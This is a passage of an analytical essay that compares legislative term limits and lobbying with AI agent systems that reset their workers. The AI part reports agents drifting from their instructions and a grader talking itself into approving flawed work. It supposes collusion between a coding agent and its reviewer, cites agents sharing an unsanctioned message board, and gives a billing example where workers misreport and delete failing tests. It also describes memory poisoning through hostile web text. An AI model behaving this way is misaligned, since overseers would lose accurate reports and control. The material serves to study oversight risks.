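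Governors seem to gain little power from knowing more than legislators. Only seven of 97 legislators told Butcher they relied a lot on the governor's office for information, and newer members relied on it no more than others did. Party mattered more, as Republicans were more likely to consult the governors, who were Republicans at the time. Governors can also be as new to state government as the members they bargain with. Their advantage probably comes more from formal powers that the legislature challenges less effectively.

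Lost expertise is one reason legislators might challenge governors less. It could explain why the decline in California was confined to health care, a difficult part of the budget. It also fits Powell's finding that governors' ratings rose mostly after limits had forced members out.

Legislators can also lose bargaining power simply because they are in a hurry. Kousser models budget negotiations as a game in which two sides divide a dollar and term limits make legislators less patient. Suppose the legislature could win 60 cents by rejecting the governor's offer and negotiating for another round. If members value money won later at 90 percent of its value now, the governor has to offer at least 54 cents. If they value it at 50 percent, 30 cents is enough. The governor gains 24 cents even though the legislators know as much as before. Similarly, one legislative staff member told Cain and Kousser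 that members with little time were easier to win over with projects for their own districts.

The budget studies cannot separate the effects of impatience from those of inexperience, because members serving under term limits had both less time and less experience. In California, oversight requests and audits fell while most veteran members were still in office, which is evidence against inexperience as the cause. However, staff cuts may have caused much of that decline, and oversight may depend on different things than budget bargaining does.

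Governors in particular benefited when legislatures became less able or less willing to resist, probably because governors have formal powers such as the veto. Agency officials have no veto and depend more on knowing things that legislators don't, or on staying after legislators leave.

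## Lobbyists: more needed for information, less able to trade on friendships

Lobbyists offer their clients knowledge, such as what a clause in an insurance bill would do, and access, because legislators who know a lobbyist will agree to a meeting and listen. Inexperienced members should need the knowledge more, but turnover breaks the ties that give lobbyists access.

Suppose one lobbyist has spent fifteen years getting to know forty members of a legislature, and a bank, a casino and a hospital chain all pay for introductions to them. Another lobbyist works only for the hospital chain and is an expert on hospital finance. If an election replaces half the legislature, the first lobbyist may lose twenty friends. There will also be many more members who need the expert to explain hospital finance. The expert still has to get meetings with them, so turnover can make work harder for both lobbyists,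 but it should reduce the first one's advantage.

Some knowledge also loses value. A former legislator who becomes a lobbyist may know what old colleagues privately care about, but that knowledge is worth little once those colleagues have gone. Strickland (2023), in *The contingent value of connections*, distinguishes it from the policy expertise that any lobbyist can acquire. Outlasting the members therefore helps lobbyists only if what they offer doesn't depend on who the members are.

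### Whom Michigan's legislators consult

Sarbaugh-Thompson and Thompson's *Implementing Term Limits*, the longest study of a single state, supports the prediction that legislators would rely more on lobbyists for information. It draws on thirteen years of research and 460 interviews to assess how Michigan's legislature changed. Sarbaugh-Thompson told Michigan Public that voters had expected term limits to cut the ties between legislators and lobbyists, but legislators had instead become "more likely to turn to lobbyists for information". She named lobbyists and special interests as the big winners.

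The two researchers also wrote a report on Michigan's experience. According to the summary in Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* (2018), legislators considering bills in committee relied on organised groups and lobbyists, partisan and nonpartisan staff, and agency officials. Before term limits, they also got important information and guidance from local officials. Afterward, the interest groups that recruit candidates became key sources.

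These groups have a growing role, and turnover may give them access while other groups lose it. A group that recruits a candidate and helps with the campaign has a relationship with the new member before any lobbyist in the capitol has met them. Term limits create open seats on a schedule, and each one gives such a group another chance to do this. Turnover breaks the friendships that lobbyists form with members already in office.

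The Michigan findings are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its cause. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan warned that researchers cannot isolate the effect of term limits there, partly because income per person fell from above the national average to below it over the same period. It thought term limits had mostly strengthened existing tendencies. Michigan's limits were also the strictest in the country at the time, so reliance on lobbyists may have grown less in states that allow longer service.

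Some former members would have relied on lobbyists even more. Hills, Walsh and Ivacko (2022), in *Former Michigan Legislators Overwhelmingly Favor Reforming or Abolishing Term Limits*, contacted 308 former Michigan legislators in 2020 and 2021 and received 110 responses. They asked respondents what they would do differently if they could serve again. Sixteen percent would spend more time with lobbyists because of their knowledge of specific issues, 6 percent would spend less because lobbyists are paid to argue for one side, and 78 percent would change nothing.

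These percentages amount to about eighteen people against seven, and they don't show how much time members had spent with lobbyists in the first place. The survey also has no comparison group from before term limits. But the comments suggest that many members found lobbyists useful without fully trusting them. One advised future legislators to treat lobbyists and their clients as experts, but to take the information they provide and "weigh it accordingly." Others thought members should rely more on the legislature's nonpartisan offices. The influence of lobbyists and special interests was also among former members' most common complaints about the job.

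### What lobbyists report

*On the Outside Looking In* (Moncrief and Thompson, 2001), an early survey of lobbyists in five states with term limits, found a strong consensus that influence had moved from the legislature toward the governor, the agencies and interest groups. The lobbyists agreed much less about how term limits had changed the legislature's internal workings. Their answers varied by state, partly depending on how professional the legislature was, meaning how closely it resembled a full-time job with good pay and ample staff.

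This survey has some of the same problems as the others. Before the 2000 elections, only California and Maine had replaced nearly all the members of at least one chamber because of term limits, so many of the lobbyists were describing the first years of a large disruption. All five states had limits, and lobbyists in states without them might also have reported that legislatures were losing influence. Lobbyists may have reason to overstate the influence of interest groups, since they sell their services to these groups. However, they also said that governors and agencies had gained influence, which agrees with what legislators and other observers reported.

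Veteran lobbyists in states with term limits were frustrated at having to keep building relationships and educating new members, even though lobbyists had gained influence. *K Street on main* (Strickland and Crosson, 2022) cites Mooney's chapter on lobbyists in the Joint Project's book for these complaints. Mooney also argued that lobbyists become more valuable as sources of information when turnover is high. A lobbyist may have to explain the same insurance law to a new committee every few years, which is tedious but gives the lobbyist repeated chances to shape what members think the law does.

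According to Strickland and Crosson, new members also often hesitate to meet lobbyists because they think lobbyists are corrupt. This would delay any benefit lobbyists get from the members' inexperience. It would hurt lobbyists who rely on personal contact more than it would hurt those whose clients publish research that members can read without a meeting.

### Counting the clients who share a lobbyist

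Strickland and Crosson looked for evidence of lost access in public registers of lobbyists and their clients. They focused on multi-client lobbyists, who register to represent two or more interests in the same session. They reasoned that a good relationship with a committee chair is useful to almost any client, while expertise in hospital finance is useful mainly to hospitals, so lobbyists who sell access should have more clients than those who sell expertise. If turnover makes access less valuable, clients should be less concentrated among a few lobbyists.

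To measure this, they treated each state's clients as points in a network and drew a line between two clients whenever they shared a lobbyist. The density of the network compares the number of lines with the number of possible pairs of clients:

density = E ÷ (g(g − 1)/2) = 2E/(g(g − 1))

Here g is the number of clients and E is the number of connections between them. The density is 0 if no two clients share a lobbyist and 1 if a single lobbyist represents all of them. It can exceed 1 in theory, because each lobbyist that two clients share counts as a separate connection, but actual values rarely exceed 0.2.

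Strickland and Crosson illustrate the calculation with the first twenty entries in Alaska's register for 2000. These contain twenty clients, who could form 190 pairs. Three lobbyists have two clients each, which connects three pairs and gives a density of 3/190, or 0.016. The first twenty entries for 2020 contain eighteen clients with eleven connections out of a possible 153, a density of 0.072. These excerpts are too small to show how lobbying in Alaska changed.

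The measure gives extra weight to lobbyists with many clients. A lobbyist with two clients creates one connection, while a lobbyist with ten creates 45. Density is therefore good for detecting the rise of a few dominant lobbyists, but the number of connections can change much faster than the number of contracts.

The full data cover the American states from 1986 to 2013. Strickland and Crosson collected many of the lists from state libraries and archives, and others from a published directory and the National Institute on Money in State Politics. Average density rose from 0.017 in 1989 to 0.032 in 2011, so multi-client lobbying became much more common during a period when many states adopted term limits. The question is whether it would have grown even more without term limits.

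Their first test concerned turnover of any kind, whether members retired, lost an election or reached a limit. In simplified form, the version that looks only at changes within each state is:

density = β × turnover + controls + state's usual level + national level in that year + error

The controls include the legislature's size, its spending on staff and the state's rules on who must register as a lobbyist. The estimates of β were negative in every version of the model. When turnover rose by about ten percentage points, density fell by about 0.0046.

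The second test replaced turnover with a variable for whether term limits were in effect. Because states' limits took effect in different years, a standard model of this kind can give misleading results, so Strickland and Crosson also tried two alternatives. One allowed each state to follow its own trend. The other predicted density without using term limits, then compared the prediction errors from before and after limits in the states that had them. Term limits were associated with lower density in every version. Density in the states that later adopted limits had also moved in step with density in the other states beforehand, as this kind of comparison requires.

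Their main estimate is that term limits lowered density by about 0.0053. The table converts this and the other results into numbers of connections in a state with 100 clients, who can form 4,950 pairs.

| Measure | Density | Connections among 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average state, 1989 | 0.017 | 84 |
| Average state, 2011 | 0.032 | 158 |
| Estimated effect of term limits | −0.0053 | −26 |
| Estimated effect of 10 points more turnover | −0.0046 | −23 |
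| Estimated effect of turnover rising from 10% to 40% | −0.0134 | −67 |

The estimated effect of term limits is about a third of the average increase between 1989 and 2011, and about a sixth of the 2011 average. This is a meaningful reduction in multi-client lobbying, but it doesn't come close to ending it. Strickland and Crosson compare the effect with an overall average density of 0.00307, which would make it look enormous, but that figure is probably a misprint because the averages for 1989 and 2011 are both several times larger.

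They also describe the loss of 23 connections as about 23 dissolved contracts. This may greatly overstate the number of contracts that ended, because 23 connections disappear when a lobbyist with 24 clients loses one of them.

### What a less concentrated network means

Lower density shows that clients became less concentrated but doesn't explain why. Strickland and Crosson argue that if clients mainly hired lobbyists for their expertise, higher turnover should have increased multi-client lobbying, because inexperienced legislators would favour experts, who would then attract more clients. They found the opposite and concluded that relationships had lost value.

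But growing demand for expertise could also reduce density. A hospital association that once shared a well-connected lobbyist with a bank and a casino might hire a specialist in hospital finance, or send one of its own employees to the capitol. That would remove connections from the network even if the old lobbyist's friendships were as useful as ever. The result is good evidence that well-connected generalists lost ground to other lobbyists, but it doesn't show how much of this happened because access became less valuable and how much because knowledge became more valuable.

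Contracts are also weak evidence of whether lobbyists get what they want. The registers don't record what clients paid, how often lobbyists met legislators or which bills changed as a result. Ten specialists with one client each may have more influence over a legislature than one generalist with ten clients. Strickland and Crosson accept that their findings are compatible with the research on information. They suggest that turnover may break particular relationships while making lobbyists in general more influential as sources of information.

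Still, the concentration of clients matters to the groups that pay for lobbying. A client cannot watch its lobbyist at work, and a lobbyist with many clients can neglect some of them or charge several for the same hour. Clients' interests may also conflict. Strickland and Crosson cite a 1996 study that found 220 state lobbyists registered for both tobacco and health-care interests. One tobacco lobbyist had 42 clients. If term limits make such arrangements less common, lobbyists may represent their clients better, regardless of how their influence over legislators changes.

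Michigan would have been ideal for comparing the two kinds of evidence. Its turnover jumped from 19.6 percent to 59.6 percent between 2001 and 2003, one of the largest changes in Strickland and Crosson's data, and the interviews show whom legislators were consulting. But Michigan doesn't require lobbyists to register again each session, so old clients accumulate on its lists and inflate the density. Strickland and Crosson therefore left the state out of their averages and adjusted for the problem in their models.

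### Former legislators who lobby

Former legislators are a clearer test, because much of what they sell is their connection to particular colleagues. Term limits increase the supply of former legislators, but Strickland (2020), in *The Declining Value of Revolving‐Door Lobbyists*, found that interest groups hire fewer of them to lobby when turnover is higher. With high turnover, the colleagues who would have returned their calls have often left too. If former legislators were valuable simply because they knew how a legislature works, lobbying firms could hire more of them as more members left office.

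In his 2023 article, Strickland examined how many clients former legislators attract as lobbyists. He matched lists of lobbyists from around 1949, 1959, 1973, 1989 and 2009 with the names of former legislators. The data include more than 102,000 lobbyist entries, 2,874 of them for former legislators. On average, former legislators had about 2.6 more clients than other lobbyists. Income records from five states suggest that the number of clients is a reasonable guide to a lobbyist's value, since former legislators earned more in total but not noticeably more per client.

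This advantage was about 0.09 clients smaller for each additional percentage point of turnover. Some states, including California, register whole lobbying firms, which can make every lobbyist in a firm appear to represent all of its clients. Without those states, the difference was about 0.04 clients. A ten-point increase in turnover would therefore reduce a former legislator's advantage over other lobbyists by about 0.4 to 0.9 clients, a noticeable part of the average of 2.6.

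Strickland found no link between turnover and the number of clients other lobbyists had, but those lobbyists may still have gained the clients that former legislators lost. Former legislators make up less than 3 percent of the lobbyists in the data, so if their lost clients had spread out among everyone else, the average would hardly have changed.

The effect of turnover was also stronger in legislatures with more permanent staff. Strickland suggests that former staff can offer clients some of the same inside experience as former legislators, and that lobbyists in these states can approach current staff as well as members. A former legislator whose old colleagues have left therefore faces more competition. In a legislature with few staff, even a poorly connected former member may be one of the best people available. The registers don't identify former staff, so he could not test this explanation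 directly.

These results are better evidence about turnover than about term limits. Strickland measured turnover over the ten years before each set of lists, and only the 2009 lists date from after term limits began removing members. Much of the evidence therefore concerns the decline in turnover during the twentieth century, when members stayed longer and former legislators became more valuable as lobbyists. It is reasonable to expect term limits to have reversed some of that gain in value, but a term-limited legislature differs in other ways. For example, its members know well in advance who will leave, so lobbyists and clients can prepare.

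Strickland and Crosson cite a study of Congress that links the loss more directly to particular relationships. Lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost an average of more than $180,000 in lobbying revenue when that senator left office. Their policy knowledge had not changed, so the drop suggests that clients had been paying partly for their connection to the senator.

### Where the campaign money went

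Campaign contributions also show how interest groups adapted. As described earlier, Apollonio and La Raja found that party leaders lost much of their financial advantage under term limits. Their figures for other members show whether the money moved from leaders to everyone else. The amounts are again in 2002 dollars per thousand residents of the legislator's district.

| Average contributions to | Before | After | Change |
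|---|---|---|---|
| Committee chairs, states with limits | $1,138 | $660 | −$478 |
| Ordinary members, states with limits | $839 | $693 | −$146 |
| Committee chairs, states without limits | $794 | $899 | +$105 |
| Ordinary members, states without limits | $724 | $790 | +$66 |

Contributions to ordinary members fell too, but by much less. Party leaders received about 3.2 times as much as ordinary members before term limits and about 1.7 times as much afterward. In the states without limits, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 3.2. Apollonio and La Raja's estimate of the fall in lower houses amounts to more than $200,000 for one member of the California Assembly.

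They interpret the pattern as a move from "wholesale" to "retail" lobbying. In wholesale lobbying, an interest group gives money to a powerful leader who can deliver other members' votes. When leaders serve only briefly and control fewer votes, the group has to approach members one at a time. The tobacco companies' response to term limits fits this interpretation.

Average contributions fell, but interest groups may not have spent less overall, because Apollonio and La Raja counted only money given to incumbents running for re-election. Term limits create open seats, and a group that wants to know a district's next member might give to a candidate who isn't yet in office. If Michigan's recruiting groups also pay for campaigns, a study of incumbents would miss some of their most important contributions.

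Retail lobbying takes work that isn't reflected in contributions. A group may have to meet dozens of new legislators after each election, learn what each of them wants and explain its issues again. Large organisations with members in every district may find this easy. It may be much harder for a small charity that used to rely on a single sympathetic chair, even though the charity no longer has to compete with a lobbyist who has known that chair for twenty years.

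### Bills that interest groups write

Model bills could provide more direct evidence of influence over policy. These are ready-made drafts that interest groups offer to legislators, often in several states at once. Inexperienced members who want to pass something quickly have good reason to use them, and a few new members in California admitted relying on lobbyists for most of their bills.

That admission doesn't show that term limits increased copying, because new members may do the same in any legislature. Researchers could compare bills with published model bills to measure how much each member copies in their first, second and later terms. If first-term members copy equally often in states with and without limits, term limits increase copying only by increasing the number of first-term members. If they copy more in states with limits, short time horizons or the lack of experienced colleagues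 may also contribute.

Research should also follow copied bills after they are introduced. A committee with experienced members might notice an exemption for one company in a model bill and remove it. California's committees stopped a smaller share of bills after term limits, so copied text may have been more likely to get through unchanged. But a group doesn't control a member who copies its bill if the member wanted the same law anyway.

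### Which lobbyists gained

The national survey of legislators found little change in the influence of interest groups, while lobbyists in states with limits thought it had grown. These results are easier to reconcile if term limits helped some lobbyists and hurt others. A legislator who rates interest groups as a whole may give them the same score as before, even if a former Speaker's lobbying firm has lost clients and a trade association with a large research department has become more useful.

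The evidence that well-connected lobbyists lost influence is fairly consistent. Clients became less concentrated where limits took effect, and former legislators attracted fewer additional clients where turnover was high. The evidence that lobbyists became more important as sources of information comes mostly from interviews and opinions, but it agrees with what is known about new members' lack of experience. Neither body of evidence measures how often lobbyists changed a law. Strickland also leaves open whether former legislators' requests fail more often in legislatures with high turnover.

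Strickland and Crosson think term limits might increase political equality. Lobbyists with exclusive connections charge high fees, and businesses hire them more often than poorer groups do. If those connections lose value, groups that could never afford them may be better able to compete. But expertise is also expensive. A bank can pay economists to study a proposed tax, while the people who would benefit from the tax may have nobody to check the bank's figures. Term limits can therefore make lobbyists more equal without making the interests they represent more equal.

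Lobbyists probably gain more power from members' inexperience when no one challenges what they tell new members. Some former legislators in the survey by Hills and colleagues valued lobbyists as an easy way to hear several sides of an issue. That works when hospitals and insurers disagree about a bill and both can afford to send lobbyists. It works less well when one trade wants a licensing rule that would keep out competitors, because the potential competitors often don't know about the bill. A veteran member might remember why the legislature rejected the rule last time, but a new member may hear only from the trade that wants it.

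## What a reset erases from an AI agent system and what it leaves

A new legislator who hears only one side of a bill can still phone a former member or look up the last debate, but a reset AI agent has only its training and whatever the system around it supplies. The agent's decisions therefore depend heavily on which parts of that system survive the reset and who wrote them.

### Where an agent system keeps its state

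The most permanent part is the model's weights, the numbers that its developer sets during training. The agents' work doesn't change them. If ten agents run on the same model, they share the same knowledge and tendencies, and so will their replacements.

Each worker also has a context, which usually begins with instructions from the operator, the person or organisation that configures and runs the system. A program called a harness sends the context to the model and carries out the actions the model specifies, such as opening a file. It then adds the results to the context, which therefore grows with every step.

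A context has a maximum length, so the harness must eventually shorten it or start again. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes two methods. In compaction, the model summarises the earlier part of the conversation and the same agent continues with the shorter version. In a reset, a new agent starts by reading a handoff file that the previous agent left. A reset erases any compaction summary that has not been saved elsewhere.

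Other parts of the system lie outside the context. A memory store is a database or set of files that remains after a session ends and can be read by later sessions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service in which several agents can write to one store, and an audit log shows which agent and session each entry came from. A task queue lists the work that is waiting, in progress or finished.

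Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, can also outlast the agent that uses them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps credentials in a vault that the model can't reach. When an agent needs an outside service, a separate program fetches the credential and makes the call. Resetting the agent doesn't cancel this access, so its replacement has the same access.

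The same system keeps a log of everything that happens in a session. Anthropic added it partly because compaction permanently discards some details, and nobody can be sure which ones later steps will need. The log preserves the discarded details, but they affect a later worker only if someone retrieves them.

The table shows what happens to each part when a system resets one worker.

| Part | What it holds | Does the reset clear it? |
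|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model learned in training | No |
| Worker's context | Instructions, messages, tool results and the worker's reasoning | Yes |
| Compaction summary | A short version of the worker's earlier context | Yes, unless something saved a copy |
| Memory store | Notes and progress files for later sessions | No |
| Task queue | Work that is waiting, in progress or finished | No |
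| Credentials | Access to outside services | No |
| Logs | A record of what each agent did | No |
| Finished work | Code, documents, sent emails | No |
| Orchestrator's context | The plan and the workers' reports | No, unless the system resets the orchestrator too |
| Operator's settings | Instructions, schedules and permissions | No |

Restarting an agent is different from resetting it. If the harness crashes in Anthropic's system, a new harness loads the session log and resumes from the last event. KubeStellar's *Architecture*, the documentation for an open-source software project's system of coding agents, warns of a similar effect. Claude Code, which runs those agents, restores an agent's previous conversation when it restarts. If the agent had scheduled recurring work for itself, that schedule comes back too, even if its new instructions forbid it. An operator could think a new agent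 had taken over when the old one had resumed.

### Who decides what the workers do

The part that assigns work can be an AI agent, a script or a person. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, that part is a lead agent, which plans the research and creates subagents to search for different things at the same time. The lead agent first saves its plan to memory so that the plan isn't lost if the context exceeds 200,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes) and the system cuts it off.

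Each subagent works in its own context and sends back a condensed report. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's advice, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens but typically returns only 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent decides what the subagents look for and is the only one that receives all the reports. But it doesn't see most of the material behind them, so what it learns depends on what the subagents include.

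KubeStellar's system, called Hive, relies more on scripts. KubeStellar's *hive* describes a version in which a script called the governor counts the waiting problem reports and code changes every five minutes and decides how often each agent runs. When more than twenty are waiting, the agent that sorts them runs every ten minutes, and the agents for long-term design and community outreach stop. Another script decides which items the agents see and leaves out any that a person has put on hold. The scripts keep applying the operator's choices to every new agent, though they have no aims of their own.

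A system can also work without an orchestrator. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes sixteen agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. In each of nearly 2,000 sessions, a new agent started in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, with no earlier context. It chose a task and claimed it by writing a small text file, so that no other agent would take it. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

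Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and other surroundings the agents used to judge their progress. When new features kept breaking old ones, Carlini added stricter automatic checks on new code. Nobody told individual agents what to do next, but the tests defined success for all of them. A bad test would have led both an agent and its replacements to solve the wrong problem.

### Why some operators reset their agents

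Andy Anderson, who runs Hive, wipes its agents' contexts at the start of every cycle. A cycle lasts 15 minutes to two hours, depending on the agent. *Intentional Amnesia* (Anderson, 2026) argues that agents with long contexts drift away from their instructions. After a few hours, his agents began to interpret rules they had followed to the letter, skip work that seemed unimportant and invent procedures. One agent with eight hours of context concluded that someone had already recorded a critical bug elsewhere, but nobody had.

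Under Anderson's design, each new agent reads a policy file and the current list of problems, does its work and loses its context. Agents should therefore treat the same problem the same way on Monday morning and Friday night. If an agent makes a bad decision, Anderson can examine the policy file and the input instead of reconstructing six hours of reasoning.

Anthropic's work supports some of this argument. In its advice on managing context, Anthropic notes that models may retrieve information and reason less precisely as their contexts grow. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work prematurely when it seemed to be approaching its context limit. Resets fixed this "context anxiety", but compaction did not.

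The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped finishing early, and Anthropic removed the resets from its harness. That weakens the case for using resets to prevent early finishing, but it is weaker evidence about drift, since a model can work steadily through a long session while slowly departing from its instructions. KubeStellar's documentation lists a later model, Opus 4.7, for one of Hive's agents, so Anderson's concern also applied to newer models.

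Anderson's evidence comes from running one system, without a matched group of agents that kept their contexts. The resets also weren't enough on their own. KubeStellar found that language models don't reliably follow even absolute prohibitions, so it uses scripts to block actions such as closing a problem report that a person has put on hold. This makes it hard to tell how much of Hive's reliability comes from the resets and how much from the scripts.

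A fresh context can also make a reviewer more independent. An agent that grades its own work tends to praise it. In Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a separate grader judges an agent's work without seeing the reasoning that produced it. But separation alone didn't make Anthropic's evaluators strict. In early runs, one found real problems and then talked itself into approving the work. It judged reasonably only after several rounds of changes to its instructions.

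Resets might also prevent lasting arrangements between agents. Suppose a coding agent and a reviewing agent work together for weeks, and the reviewer comes to approve the coder's work with little scrutiny in return for quick fixes elsewhere. If the system clears both contexts every hour, the pair would have to recreate the arrangement each time or leave a record of it somewhere. That record could be in a place the operator didn't intend. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had shared an unsanctioned message board.

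### What the next agent doesn't know

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares an agent project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. In its tests, agents sometimes ran out of context halfway through building a feature and left no notes. The next agent had to guess what had happened and spent a long time getting the basic program to work again. Later in a project, a new agent sometimes saw how much had already been built and declared the job finished.

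Anthropic responded by giving the agents more to read. The first agent in a project lists the required features, more than 200 in one example, and marks them all as failing. Later agents read the list and a progress file, build one feature at a time and update the record. According to AI Engineer (2026), the company chose a strict data format for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite it. Another weakness of a shared record is therefore that any agent that can update it can also damage it.

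The most useful entries may be those about failure. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) advises agents to record approaches that didn't work and why, because otherwise later sessions will try them again. Its example note records that one method for solving a set of equations was unsuitable and names the method that replaced it. Without that note, a new agent has good reason to start with the same method, particularly if it runs on the same model.

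Lost constraints are harder to notice than lost progress. AAIF, a foundation for open agent software, warns that one agent's summary for the next can leave out an important constraint. Suppose an operator asks an agent to prepare a price change but not to contact customers before Monday. The handoff file lists the new prices and the unfinished emails but omits the instruction to wait until Monday. The next agent sends the emails on Friday and cannot tell from its context that this is wrong.

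Resets also take time and cost money. Each new agent has to read the files and work out where the project stands, and Anthropic found that the handoffs made its system slower and more complicated. Operators can save time and money by keeping the handoff file short, but a shorter file leaves out more of what the previous agent knew.

### One wrong line and three generations of workers

An error can outlast the agent that made it. Suppose a company uses an orchestrator and ten workers to move its billing software to a new database. The system resets each worker after every task, but all the workers read and add to one progress file. They work in three rounds of ten tasks, so the project goes through three generations of workers.

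In the first generation, one worker runs the customer refund tests. Two tests fail because the test server is briefly offline. When they pass on a second run, the worker writes in the progress file that the refund tests are unreliable and that later workers can ignore occasional failures. The system then resets the worker. The server's error message is still in the log, but nobody has a reason to look for it.

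Ten new workers read the file, and three of them work on refunds. One of the three makes a mistake that pays some customers twice, and a refund test fails. Without the note, the worker would probably have investigated, but instead it reports that refunds are finished apart from the usual test failures. The orchestrator sees only this report and marks the task complete.

In the third generation, a worker is assigned to make the tests run faster. It finds two entries that describe the refund tests as unreliable and deletes those tests. Another worker uses the refund figures to build the monthly accounts. The company's payments and accounts are now wrong, and the tests that would have revealed the problem are gone.

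The second entry exists only because a worker believed the first, though the two look like independent confirmation. The claim also became stronger, with "occasional" failures turning into "usual" ones, and the time of the original failure, which might have led someone to the server fault, never entered the file. According to UT Austin teaching slides on agent orchestration, source links, qualifiers and open questions disappear first when agents summarise each other's summaries.

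Whether such an error survives depends on how many workers rely on it and how often they check. If each worker who relies on the line has a probability *q* of checking and correcting it, the probability that it survives *n* of them is:

survival = (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose *q* is 10 percent. If three workers in each later generation rely on the line, it has a 73 percent chance of surviving the second generation and a 53 percent chance of surviving both the second and third. If all ten workers in each generation rely on it, the chances fall to 35 and 12 percent. Errors on obscure subjects should therefore last longer than errors that affect everyone's work.

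But the formula assumes that the workers decide independently. Workers that run on the same model and read the same file will often make the same choice. If the first one accepts the line, the others probably will too, so extra workers may catch fewer errors than the formula predicts.

A true but misleading note can be harder to correct than a false one. Suppose the first worker writes that the security reviewer rejected three changes over minor points, but omits that the reviewer also rejected a fourth, which would have exposed customers' card numbers. A later worker who checks the note will find that it is true, and the orchestrator may then send the reviewer fewer changes. That would weaken security even if the first worker didn't intend it.

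Keeping the first worker wouldn't guarantee a better result. The server's error message would have remained in its context, so the worker might have corrected itself when the tests kept passing. It might also have become more convinced that it was right, like Anderson's agent with the missing bug report. Resets stop that worker from building further on its mistake, but they leave every later worker able to do so.

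The outcome also depends on where the line is. If the orchestrator repeats it in each assignment, all ten workers receive it, whether or not they open the progress file. Anthropic worried about something similar when it designed a planning agent for its coding system. It told the planner to avoid detailed technical decisions because a mistake in the plan could spread through everything the other agents built.

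### How much stored memory steers later agents

Experiments suggest that agents often accept what they find in storage. AAIF reports that Shub Argha at Arcade.dev, a company that makes tools for agents, ran controlled tests of how one agent's stored context contaminates another's work. A warning that the context came from another agent reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8 percent to 33.3 percent. Agents thus seem to trust unlabelled notes more than they should, though these rates may not hold for ordinary progress files.

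Even notes that were correct when an agent wrote them can mislead later agents. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a test in which facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent with no memory scored 0.31. An agent that kept adding entries to its memory scored 0.21, as did a version in which the latest entry took precedence. In this test, operators would have done better to wipe the memory store along with the context. However, the test deliberately reversed the facts, and most projects change less abruptly.

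Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) studied what agents should remember across sessions, partly by having Claude play the video game *Pokémon Red*. In one run, the model saved a note with the wrong location for a building. It then repeatedly fell into the same trap and went in circles, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The model escaped only after a separate process compared the note with the original session log and corrected it. Until then, the model had followed the note, even though the log contained the right information.

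Keeping more notes didn't produce better play. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps, recording battles, items and characters indiscriminately, and won one of the game's badges. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans, strategies and tested rules, and won four. A third model, Opus 5.5, finished the game. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the later models were also much better at planning and reading the screen. But many of Sonnet 3.7's notes soon became outdated, and it spent much of its effort searching through them.

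Anthropic saw a clearer difference between kinds of notes in a test of database questions, where agents could learn from their wrong answers. Sonnet 4.6 mostly saved untested guesses, while Opus 5 saved rules it had checked, along with earlier answers and warnings about traps. According to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, untested guesses and outdated records interfered with later tasks. A worker that saves a guess without marking it as one leaves its successors in much the same position as the billing workers.

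The researchers also found that memory helped less when they told agents to save only their failures. This suggests that deciding in advance what agents may remember can make them worse at the job. The company's earlier advice to record failed approaches is consistent with this result, because the file also listed finished work and known limitations.

Later agents benefit from good notes. In a test with 25 questions about company documents, Opus 5 met 61 percent of the grading criteria when it could use both a search tool and a set of linked notes, and 53 percent with search alone. A few questions could account for that difference, and the notes gave no clear advantage on another task, where a single document usually contained the answer. Harvey, a legal software company, reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its own tests once they could carry lessons from one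 session to the next. That is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because it is a customer's result in a product announcement.

Someone can also plant a memory deliberately. Anthropic's memory stores let agents read and write by default, and *Claude Managed Agents*, a third-party guide to the service, warns that hostile text on a web page could lead an agent to save malicious content. Agents in later sessions would then treat that content as trusted memory. A reset after the attack would remove the web page from the agent's context but leave the planted entry in the store. The replacement agent would find it harder to recognise the attack than the agent that had read the page.

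Bronsdon cites a 2026 survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that the field "concentrates more heavily on accumulating and retrieving state", such as memories, than on governing or removing it. Operators do have considerable control over storage. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets them decide where and how to keep the data. They can also add instructions while an agent is working. In Anthropic's guide for scientists, a script periodically checks a shared file for new instructions and inserts them into the agent's context, so anyone who can edit that file can redirect the work.

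The process that corrected the *Pokémon* note, which Anthropic calls "dreaming", has a similar reach. It runs between sessions, reviews what agents did and rewrites the memory store. It can combine lessons from many agents and load the most important ones at the start of each new context. Operators can approve the changes first or let the process make them automatically. According to 杨, loading too much memory in this way makes models worse at following their instructions. An operator who resets agents to keep them close to the rules could therefore undo some of the benefit by giving each new agent too many of its predecessors' notes.

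## Does resetting agents hand control to whatever persists? The argument premise by premise

Old notes can undo part of what a reset achieves, but that alone doesn't put anyone in control. Critics of term limits made a stronger claim about legislatures. Applied to AI agents, it becomes what we can call the argument from persistence:

1. Reset agents lose knowledge they need to judge their instructions.
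2. Something that persists around them holds that knowledge.
3. The agents cannot check the information it gives them.
4. It has, or carries, aims that differ from those of the people in charge.
5. It therefore gains effective control.

Effective control means decisions follow those other aims while the people in charge keep their formal authority. The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the aims don't differ, for example, the agents merely rely on a helpful source, as new legislators mostly seem to have relied on staff.

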